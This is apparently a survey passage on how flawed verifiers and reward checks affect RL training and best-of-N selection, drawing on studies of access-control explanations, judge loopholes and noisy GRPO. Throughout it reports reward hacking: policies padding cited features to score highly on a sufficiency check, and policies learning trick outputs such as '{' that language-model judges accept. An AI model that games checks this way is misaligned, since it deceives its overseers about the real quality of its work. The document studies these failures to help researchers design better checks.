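Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether such an audit predicts what happens in training. They needed a task where a program could compute the true quality of every output, so they chose explanations of access-control decisions. The decisions come from a gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool. The gate considers ten features, such as the user's role, the authentication level and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the gate's decision for each one.

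The program can therefore also compute why the gate decided as it did. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any one feature breaks that guarantee. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences. A second program extracts the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taken for whichever reason it covers best. The true reward is the F1 of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. It measures faithfulness to the gate's reasons and doesn't depend on how the policy produced the explanation.

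The researchers then built seven degraded checks, each with one flaw, and audited them on explanations of 60 requests. There were six types of explanation: faithful, partial, padded with every feature, bare, wrong about the decision, and citing only irrelevant features. The table shows the audit results next to the true reward after training. The true reward was 0.731 at the start of every run. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

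| Check | Flaw | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the cited reasons | 0.504 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.208 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.043 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
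| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.030 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale rules | Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model, Claude Haiku, extracts the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

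All the selection errors except the judge's come from an audit on a single gate. The judge's selection error and the signed gaps come from a second audit, on the gates used in training. Changing the gates alone moved some results noticeably. In the second audit, the outcome-only check's selection error fell to 0.453 and the recall-only check's rose to 0.193.

An outcome-only check ranks explanations at close to chance because faithful and unfaithful ones usually state the same correct decision and tie. By contrast, a check with stale rules still ranked explanations almost perfectly, even when deleting one important rule changed 10% of all decisions.

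### What happened in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each check. At every step the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the exact program scored them all without influencing the training.

In the first run with the sufficiency check, the check's average score on held-out cases reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The average number cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations got shorter in both runs, so monitoring only their length would have missed the change.

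Padding is rewarded because the sufficiency check never penalises an irrelevant feature, and a sufficient set stays sufficient however many features the policy adds. Suppose that the only minimal sufficient reason consists of three features. An explanation that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. An explanation that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.46. The sufficiency check ranks them the other way round, since fixing all ten features fixes the decision but fixing two leaves it open. When the policy can't identify which features matter, citing nearly all of them is the safest way to get a high score. In one explanation from the last step of training, only three of the eight cited features mattered. It scored 1.00 on the check, but its true reward was 0.55.

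The recall-only check has the same blind spot, and its score ended at 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. The researchers recommend adding a precision term to rewards of this kind.

With the outcome-only check, 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal. In each of those steps, all eight explanations stated the right decision, so they got the same score and had an advantage of zero. The check gave a perfect score of 1.000, but true faithfulness ended at 0.714, within measurement error of where it began.

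In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a scorer with perfect ranking accuracy can teach a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores. Selection error alone doesn't reveal this problem. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer, so measuring it requires a short pilot with the policy the user plans to train. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests counting how often two responses to the same problem tie, and how often all the responses in a group get the same score. If seven responses out of eight pass, 21 of the 28 pairs tie, but the group still produces a signal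 because one response scores differently.

With 5% noise, the policy ended near the level of exact training. With 15% and 30% noise, the final true reward was below the starting point, so the researchers' term for this effect, "dilution", somewhat understates it. Scores from the noisy check fell even faster than the true reward. Noise did more harm in an earlier, unstable training set-up that had a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of each update. The 15% run in that set-up collapsed to 0.083, though that figure comes from only eight test cases.

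Checks that ranked explanations almost correctly did little damage, even when their scores were far off. The runs with stale rules ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as well as exact training, although the check scored the policy more than 0.3 below its true level. One of the two coarse-category runs did slightly worse than the researchers had predicted. The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the language-model judge, which initially scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when they were worth 0.731. The audit suggested it would not, because the judge ranked the test explanations well and scored them slightly too low. That run ended at 0.865, level with exact training, but it was only one run with one judge.

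### From selection error to damage

To relate the audit to the harm, Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true reward under exact training (0.871 on average) minus that under the flawed check. They fitted

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error on the training gates and u is the share of steps in which the eight scores were not all equal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a damage of 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only check the formula gives 0.07, less than half of the true 0.158.

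The fit has only 13 points, and the researchers ran the audit behind it after the training runs, so it describes those runs but did not predict them. They recommend a pessimistic check over an optimistic one for users who have to choose. That advice holds only when the two checks have equal selection errors. The 30% noise was pessimistic but did as much damage as the sufficiency check, because it scrambled the ranking more.

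They then rebuilt the training program in a different software framework and recorded predictions before the new runs. The effect had the same direction as before. In ten new comparisons across two model families, the sufficiency check always did damage, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the policy always cited more features than its exactly trained counterpart. The same types of failure also recurred. Optimistic checks again did more damage per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.3 before, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

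The damage was smaller in the new runs, between 0.017 and 0.096, than in the original sufficiency runs, where it averaged 0.218. In the first new run, the original formula predicted 0.311 and the result was 0.084. The researchers tested several possible causes, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision of the model, and none explained the difference. Damage also did not rise steadily with the policy's skill, although they had predicted it would. But in one model family, starting from a better policy raised the damage from a negligible 0.017 to a clear 0.087, so a policy may need some minimum competence before it can exploit a check.

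The last test used 14 real, public access policies. The audit results were similar to the earlier ones, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only check and 0.165 for the sufficiency check. Training on these policies was uninformative because the task was too easy, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. However, a model trained on artificial gates still padded its citations when the researchers gave it the real policies. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models they compared, though the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly everything, which lowers precision only slightly on these policies, so a user who looked only at F1 would have seen no problem.

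The training results come from one type of task and from models of about 4 billion parameters, since an 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the available memory. Several of the checks had only one run in the original experiment. The results support using an audit to predict which kind of failure a check will cause, but they give no formula for how bad the failure will be.

### Which errors the policy will find

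Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure largely from the check because the policy was already close to padding before training, when it cited five or six features. Exactly trained policies ended up citing about four. Other loopholes are much further from what a policy normally writes.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language-model judges that accept empty answers such as "{" or "Thought process:". A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. They therefore define

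exposure = N · p · FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that passes 95% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses earns 0.7.

They trained a small policy in 36 main runs against seven judges. In the 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first trick to become common always had the highest exposure of the 14 they tracked, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The judges' overall accuracy was a misleading guide to this risk, because more accurate judges tended to be exploited more. This fits the earlier result from Huang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original model but easier to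 fool. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

The policy exploited judges only on hard problems. If a trick earns the only pass in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, but if six of the eight pass, its advantage is only +0.58. An audit should therefore include problems that the policy usually fails.

Exposure predicts only which trick comes first, and in some runs a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. The researchers also had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on them. Without that fine-tuning, the model produced any of them in 19 of 174,760 responses and exploited nothing in the 300 steps they ran.

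When the wrong answers that pass a check are ordinary mistakes rather than tricks, samples from the policy can show where they will occur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tasks with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the initial model and counted those that passed these tests but failed a set of about 100 extra ones. The counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

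The measured errors did not predict harm. After 400 steps, a policy trained on the usual tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the extra tests. The share of false positives stayed flat throughout, which suggests that the policy kept making the same mistakes and had not learned to exploit weak tests. The reference labels also contained errors. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang could confirm that 48% were wrong, and the rest included failures caused by the tests themselves. An auditor should therefore examine a sample of the disagreements by hand before attributing them all to the check.

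Of two checks, the one with the lower false-positive rate can be worse to train against, even when both rates are known exactly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a check that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. They then narrowed the check to accept errors on one side only, for example answers that were too high. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse. With errors allowed on both sides, the model's answers stopped improving but stayed close to correct. The researchers suggest that the one-sided check pushed the model systematically towards overestimates or underestimates.

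## How many candidates can be searched before the check misleads

An audit measures a check on a fixed set of outputs. A user who runs best-of-N also needs to know how accuracy changes as N grows. If the check returns only pass or fail, accuracy on a given problem rises to a ceiling and stays there. If it returns a graded score, accuracy can rise and then fall, sometimes to below where it started.

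### The ceiling on a pass-or-fail check

Let p be the chance that one sample is correct. The user draws N independent samples, discards the ones the check rejects and submits one of the rest at random. If the check rejects them all, the user submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Write TPR and FPR for the check's true-positive and false-positive rates. The chance that a sample is correct and also passes is

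a = TPR × p,

and the chance that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = a + FPR × (1 − p).

At least one of the N samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever passing sample the user submits is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. So

success rate = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula and extends it to samples from several models. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at a/s, the check's precision on that problem, without ever falling. The table shows a check with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

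| Samples | p = 0.2: at least one correct | p = 0.2: submits a correct one | p = 0.02: at least one correct | p = 0.02: submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 73% | 16% |

The check misleads most on hard problems. At p = 0.02, there are 49 wrong solutions for every correct one, and passing the check raises the odds that a solution is correct only ninefold, to 9 to 49. After 64 samples, the model has probably written a correct solution, but the user will probably submit a wrong one.

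Wrong submissions can become more frequent while the success rate stays flat. On the hard problem, a user who draws one sample usually submits nothing, but submits a wrong solution 10% of the time. With 64 samples, the user submits a wrong solution 84% of the time. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search has a net benefit only when a/s is above one half, regardless of N.

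Since all passing samples are equally likely to be correct, the user can stop at the first one. That takes 1/s samples on average, or about 4 for the easier problem and 9 for the hard one. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping early matched the success rate of a fixed plan and used 5 to 25% less of the budget.

### False positives, false negatives and the pass mark

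Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that best-of-N accuracy has a ceiling below 100% when the check accepts some wrong solutions and rejects no correct ones. If the check instead rejects some correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones, accuracy still reaches 100%, but more slowly. They conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing false positives.

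The theorem covers each type of error separately, but most real checks make both. When a check makes both, its ceiling depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, so rejecting correct solutions lowers the ceiling too. If the check in the table accepted only 45% of correct solutions, its ceiling at p = 0.2 would drop from 69% to 53%.

Agrawal and colleagues also report error rates for several step scorers on a benchmark of labelled steps. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones, while GenPRM-7B accepts 52% of correct steps and 26% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B scores much lower on the benchmark overall, 50.5 against 65.5, but its ratio of TPR to FPR is higher, 2.0 against 1.4. If the same rates applied to whole solutions, GenPRM-7B would have the higher ceiling.

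The ceiling hardly matters when N is small. The chance that at least one wrong sample passes the check is at most N × FPR, so false positives can lower accuracy by at most that amount. If an audit has shown that the FPR is below 1%, which takes 299 clean cases, then false positives among 10 samples lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

A user who can adjust the check's pass mark should therefore set it according to N. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with a language model that estimates whether a proposed fix works. With a single attempt per bug, submitting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check discarded correct fixes and there was no second attempt. The best plan used no check for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

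### Why the average success rate is misleading

A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so putting the average p into the formula overestimates the ceiling. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. The average p is 0.2, which gives a ceiling of 69%. The real ceiling is 86% for the first half and zero for the second, an average of 43%.

This kind of spread is common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark are correct 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a correct solution to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

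Hou (2026) directly measured the effect of a check's errors in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hou started with an exact answer checker and reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random. Another version of the check tested only whether the response had the required format.

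| Way of choosing among 32 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 77.2% |
| Exact check, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, with no check | 45.5% |
| Exact check, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Format check | 21.3% |
| Exact check, 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

Reversing one verdict in ten removed 43% of the possible gain from selection. With three in ten reversed, selecting by the check did worse than taking the most common answer. With the average p of 20.9%, the formula predicts ceilings of 70% and 38% for these two checks, well above the measured 53.1% and 28.7%. Much of the gap comes from questions the model rarely or never solved. On 23% of them, none of the 32 solutions was correct, so any solution that passed was a false positive.

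For the same reason, a pass that comes only after many failures deserves less trust. On a single problem the precision doesn't change with N, but a long run of rejections suggests that the problem is hard. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by the number of attempts a model needed before the check accepted a solution, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found that 28% were false positives when the model had needed two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. Labels from two language-model judges showed the same trend, but one judge found only about half as many false positives as the experts and the other about a quarter, so a user who relied on them for reference labels would set the ceiling too high.

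The ceiling also shifts when the user changes the model that writes the solutions. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using the original tests as the check and a larger set of tests as the reference. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model also has a higher p, which may more than offset the extra wrong programs accepted, but error rates measured on the old model no longer apply. For checks that return a score, resetting the pass mark for each model largely solves this problem. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 learned scorers accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. When the mark was set so that both models' correct answers passed at the same rate, only 9 did.

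### Asking the judge again

Taking the majority verdict from several calls to a judge would raise the ceiling quickly if the judge's errors were independent. With three independent calls, a true positive rate of 90% would rise to 97.2% and a false positive rate of 10% would fall to 2.8%, raising the ceiling for the hard problem from 16% to 41%. If every call repeats the first verdict, the ceiling stays at 16%.

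Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each solution its own probability q that a judge accepts it. A majority vote of nine calls accepts a wrong solution with q = 0.3 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.75 about 95% of the time. Voting therefore makes a judge's occasional mistakes less common but its usual mistakes more common. The ceiling falls whenever voting multiplies the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR.

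Iyengar then took existing verdicts from eight language-model judges and treated each call as a call to one of the eight at random:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, nine calls relative to one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted, nine calls relative to one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling with one call | 71.8% | 56.9% |
| Average ceiling with nine calls | 71.7% | 63.8% |
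| Change in success rate, 4 to 64 samples | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the judges made mostly the same mistakes and extra calls didn't help. A user can check whether more calls would help by calling the judges repeatedly on a few dozen wrong answers. If most of those answers are accepted either nearly always or nearly never, more calls won't help.

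### Graded scores

Best-of-N with a step scorer, a learned reward model or a probe picks the solution with the highest score, so the scoring errors that matter are those at the top of the range.

Check B from the audit example scored five correct solutions between 70 and 90, one wrong solution at 95 and four wrong ones at 40 or below. Suppose that each sample is equally likely to be any of the ten. Best-of-N succeeds if the user draws at least one correct solution and never draws the one that scores 95, which has probability

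0.9^N − 0.4^N.

The chance that the highest-scoring sample is correct is 50% with one sample, 67% with three, 43% with eight and 3% with 32. The check still ranks the correct answer higher in 80% of correct-wrong pairs, but a large enough search almost always finds the kind of wrong answer that the check scores above correct ones.

If the user instead treats every score above 50 as a pass and picks among the passes at random, accuracy climbs to 83% and stays there. For check A, which scores every correct solution above every wrong one, the same change would lower the limit from 100% to 83%. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the precision of all accepted solutions under a pass mark, and the precision at the very top of the score range under a graded score.

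Choosing the solution with the highest score can be more or less accurate than relying on judges. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak checks into one. Choosing the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by pass-or-fail judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call.

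### The rise and fall in early experiments

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) were among the first to report that accuracy can fall when too many candidates are searched. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, they trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to estimate whether a solution was correct, using labels based only on the final answer, and used it to pick among a generator's solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then started to fall. They suspected that larger searches were finding solutions that fooled the verifier, and they settled on 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

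Gao and colleagues measured the effect more systematically the following year. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences and searched for outputs that the proxies scored highly.

They plotted the true score against the KL divergence, which for best-of-N follows from N alone. Rank an ordinary sample by its proxy score, and its percentile u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N has density N·u^(N−1) instead. Under that density ln u averages −1/N, so

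KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

That is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 10 for 60,000. The formula doesn't depend on the check, so it measures how hard the user has searched but not whether the search has gone wrong.

With d = √KL and the initial true score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that the true score R fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

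where α describes the early gains and β the harm from overoptimisation. They chose the best-of-N form from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. On this curve, a check whose best N is 100 would wipe out its entire gain only at around 5 million candidates.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies reached higher peak true scores. Proxies trained on more data also reached higher peaks, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the search, but its true score peaked at nearly the same KL. For a given proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower true score than best-of-N but eventually reached a higher peak.

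These curves are fitted to averages over many prompts, and estimating α and β for a new check requires a trusted score. The curves also don't explain why quality falls, since normally distributed noise only slows its rise. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) calculate in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that if score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates gains exactly ρ times as much quality as a perfect check would.

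Only some checks with other kinds of error cause quality to decline as the search grows. Reddy and Karmakar searched for short programs that reproduce given inputs and outputs, so they could measure a program's true quality by running it. In a small space of programs, the quality of those selected by a crude learned scorer peaked near N = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by N = 2,048, where an exact check reached 0.83. In a much larger space, quality under a similar scorer levelled off at about 0.19. With a stronger scorer, quality was still rising at N = 4,096, although the scorer captured a shrinking share of what an exact check would have found.

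### A contest between two tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the difference between these cases as a competition between the best-scoring correct solution and the best-scoring wrong one. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the correct one scores higher.

Suppose that on one problem the scores of correct solutions follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong solutions one with μw and σw. The move from one candidate to two helps if a random correct solution usually outscores a random wrong one. For normal scores that means μc > μw. In a large search the spread takes over, because the highest of n normal scores is roughly

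μ + σ√(2 ln n),

and the term with the larger σ eventually outgrows any fixed difference in means. This leaves four patterns:

| | Scores of correct solutions vary more | Scores of wrong solutions vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong solutions score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

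If the spreads are equal, the higher mean wins at every N.

The top right cell describes overoptimisation. Setting the two approximate maxima equal, μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n), and solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Suppose the mean gap is 1 and σc = 1. If σw is 1.3, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259. If σw is 1.5, n* is exp(2), or about 7. An audit of random pairs would barely distinguish these two checks, since their selection errors are 27% and 29%.

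Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order scale and warn that it isn't the best N. The expression √(2 ln n) is too large for small samples (for n = 100 it gives 3.0, but the highest of 100 standard normal scores averages 2.5), and the formula for n* also ignores how many solutions are correct. The exact accuracies for the two examples, if half of all samples are correct, show how much this matters:

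| Candidates | σw = 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) | σw = 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% |
| 16 | 71% | 61% |
| 64 | 69% | 50% |
| 256 | 64% | 35% |
| 1,024 | 57% | 21% |

For σw = 1.5, accuracy peaks between four and eight candidates, close to n*. For σw = 1.3, it peaks at around 16, far below n*, and searching 259 candidates takes 16 times as much computation and gives a worse result. The formula is better for comparing checks than for choosing how many candidates to search, but it correctly shows how sensitive the outcome is to a small difference in spread.

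### Scores from real checks

Yano and colleagues first confirmed the four patterns on simulated scores. They then used six learned reward models to score an existing collection of solutions to problems from mathematics, formal proof and programming benchmarks. The collection has 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and the model that attempted it.

Correct solutions scored higher on average than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71%, their scores were both higher on average and less varied, which should eventually make accuracy fall as the number of candidates grows. Yet overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates for all four reward models with full published results. With the best model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. For many problems, accuracy probably starts to fall only beyond the largest number of candidates the researchers tried,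 or never falls. Real scores are only roughly normally distributed, and on one of the mathematics sets a skewed distribution usually fitted better.

A larger search raised average accuracy but sharply lowered accuracy on some problems. On the problems where the researchers saw overoptimisation, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. They picked these problems because accuracy fell on them, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate what happens on a typical problem.

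Language-model judges show a milder effect. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs and let two judges choose among them without running the code. On a benchmark of basic tasks, the weaker judge, also Haiku 4.5, chose programs that were 84% as good as the best available at N = 2 and 73% as good at N = 32. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance.

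A judge can greatly overrate a program even when nobody has tried to write deceptive code. When the researchers asked a model for subtly wrong programs, most were correct. But among 32 ordinary attempts at a task, the program that the weaker judge overrated most scored an average of 0.53 above its true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13% of the tasks where quality varied, at least one program scored 0.8 or more despite a true quality of 0.2 or less. These are the worst cases in each set, and the judge would not always have picked them, but a larger search is more likely to include such programs.

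### Choosing N

Yano and colleagues use their analysis to derive a stopping rule that needs no reference labels. As candidate solutions to a problem are scored, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct solutions. Once there are at least 32 candidates, it stops drawing more if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number already drawn.

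The rule mainly saves computation. With a planned budget of 8,192 candidates, it cut the number used by 21% to 32% across the four reward models. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. On the problems with overoptimisation, accuracy still fell with the rule, but by less, for example to 8.6% instead of 4.9%.

The rule also assumes that the check gives correct solutions higher scores on average. If a model has found a trick that earns high scores, the solutions that use it form the upper group and the rule treats them as correct. Wrong solutions had the higher mean in 11% of the cases. The researchers count only 1.4% as cases where stopping early would do harm. In those cases, wrong solutions also had the smaller spread, so a larger search would eventually have recovered.

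*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also uses only the scores, but considers them all together. It estimates how heavy the upper tail is (how often extremely high scores occur) and relies less on the top scores when the tail is heavy. Yano and colleagues object that a heavy tail is harmless if it consists of correct solutions. The scores alone can't show whether the solutions in the tail are correct.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes an audit that uses reference labels to establish whether the top scores mislead and, separately, how many candidates can be searched before the harm begins. A simple version is to draw a few hundred candidates for each of a set of problems, label them all, and repeatedly pick random subsets of different sizes to see how the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate changes with subset size. Hard problems are best plotted separately, because accuracy on them can fall while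 the average rises.

For a pass-or-fail check, the formula lets a user extrapolate well beyond such a pilot. Iyengar's method used 32 samples per problem and a simulated check to predict success rates for up to 8,192 samples, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law. For selection by the highest score on SWE-bench, his method did worse than the power law, with an error of 3.3 points against 1.6, even though the forecasts covered at most 16 attempts. A small pilot provides the least data about the top of the score range. If a user has labelled 256 candidates and wants to search 1,000, the winner will come from outside the pilot about three times in four.

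## When training on an imperfect check still improves correctness

In best-of-N, a pass-or-fail check with fixed error rates can raise accuracy only as far as the check's precision. In reinforcement learning, the same check could in theory raise accuracy to 100%, because each update makes correct solutions slightly more common in the next batch the policy generates. Researchers disagree about how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report small losses even when a fifth of the training signal is reversed. Another 2026 study, which Gupta and Joshi review, concludes that noisy data is "destructive". The two studies examined different kinds of error, which explains much of the disagreement.

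### The J condition

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what GRPO does on a single problem when the check makes random errors. Let w be the share of the policy's solutions that are wrong. On average, a correct solution earns

J = TPR − FPR

more reward than a wrong one. (Statisticians call J Youden's index.) GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which turns this into a difference in advantage of J/σ. The size of the update also depends on how evenly right and wrong solutions are mixed, since there is little to compare if nearly all of them are of one kind. This enters as the factor w(1 − w), and it enters twice: once when the advantages shift the network's preference between the two kinds of solution, and again when the new preference changes their probabilities. The result is

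dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and t is training time.

Everything else after the minus sign is positive, so the effect of training depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong solutions disappear. If it is negative, they come to dominate, and if it is zero, the policy drifts. A positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the end result. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, J is 0.7, and the policy improves on a problem it solves half the time at about 70% of the speed it would with an exact check.

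To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed the test verdicts. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
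| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the equation. The claim that noisy and exact checks lead to the same final accuracy remains untested, because the runs with noisy checks were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, and σ can explain why. When most programs are wrong, a check that accepts 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary more, which shrinks the advantages. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the check that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. Late in training the order reverses, and the last wrong solutions disappear faster with the check that makes only false positives.

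The equation assumes that the updates are small, the groups are large enough for averages to apply, the policy solves the problem at least occasionally, and each problem evolves separately. Above all, it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether a solution is correct, and that the error rates stay fixed.

Optimisation can break that last assumption. An FPR of 0.2 is an average over the wrong solutions the policy writes now, and the check might accept 95% of one rare kind and 18% of the rest. Training would then replace ordinary mistakes with both correct solutions and mistakes of the rare kind, so accuracy would rise at first. Once nearly all the remaining wrong solutions are of the rare kind, the FPR is about 0.95 and J is about 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. From then on, training replaces correct solutions with wrong ones. This is an inference from the equation, not an experimental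 result. Rad and colleagues note that the equation gives the direction of learning at each moment even if the error rates drift, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

### Random errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and evaluated it on 90 others by running the tests. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a group of solutions with a set probability, drawn afresh each time. Training with the exact tests raised the average score from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The evaluation is small, and the 95% interval for 20% reversal includes a loss of 2.9 points.

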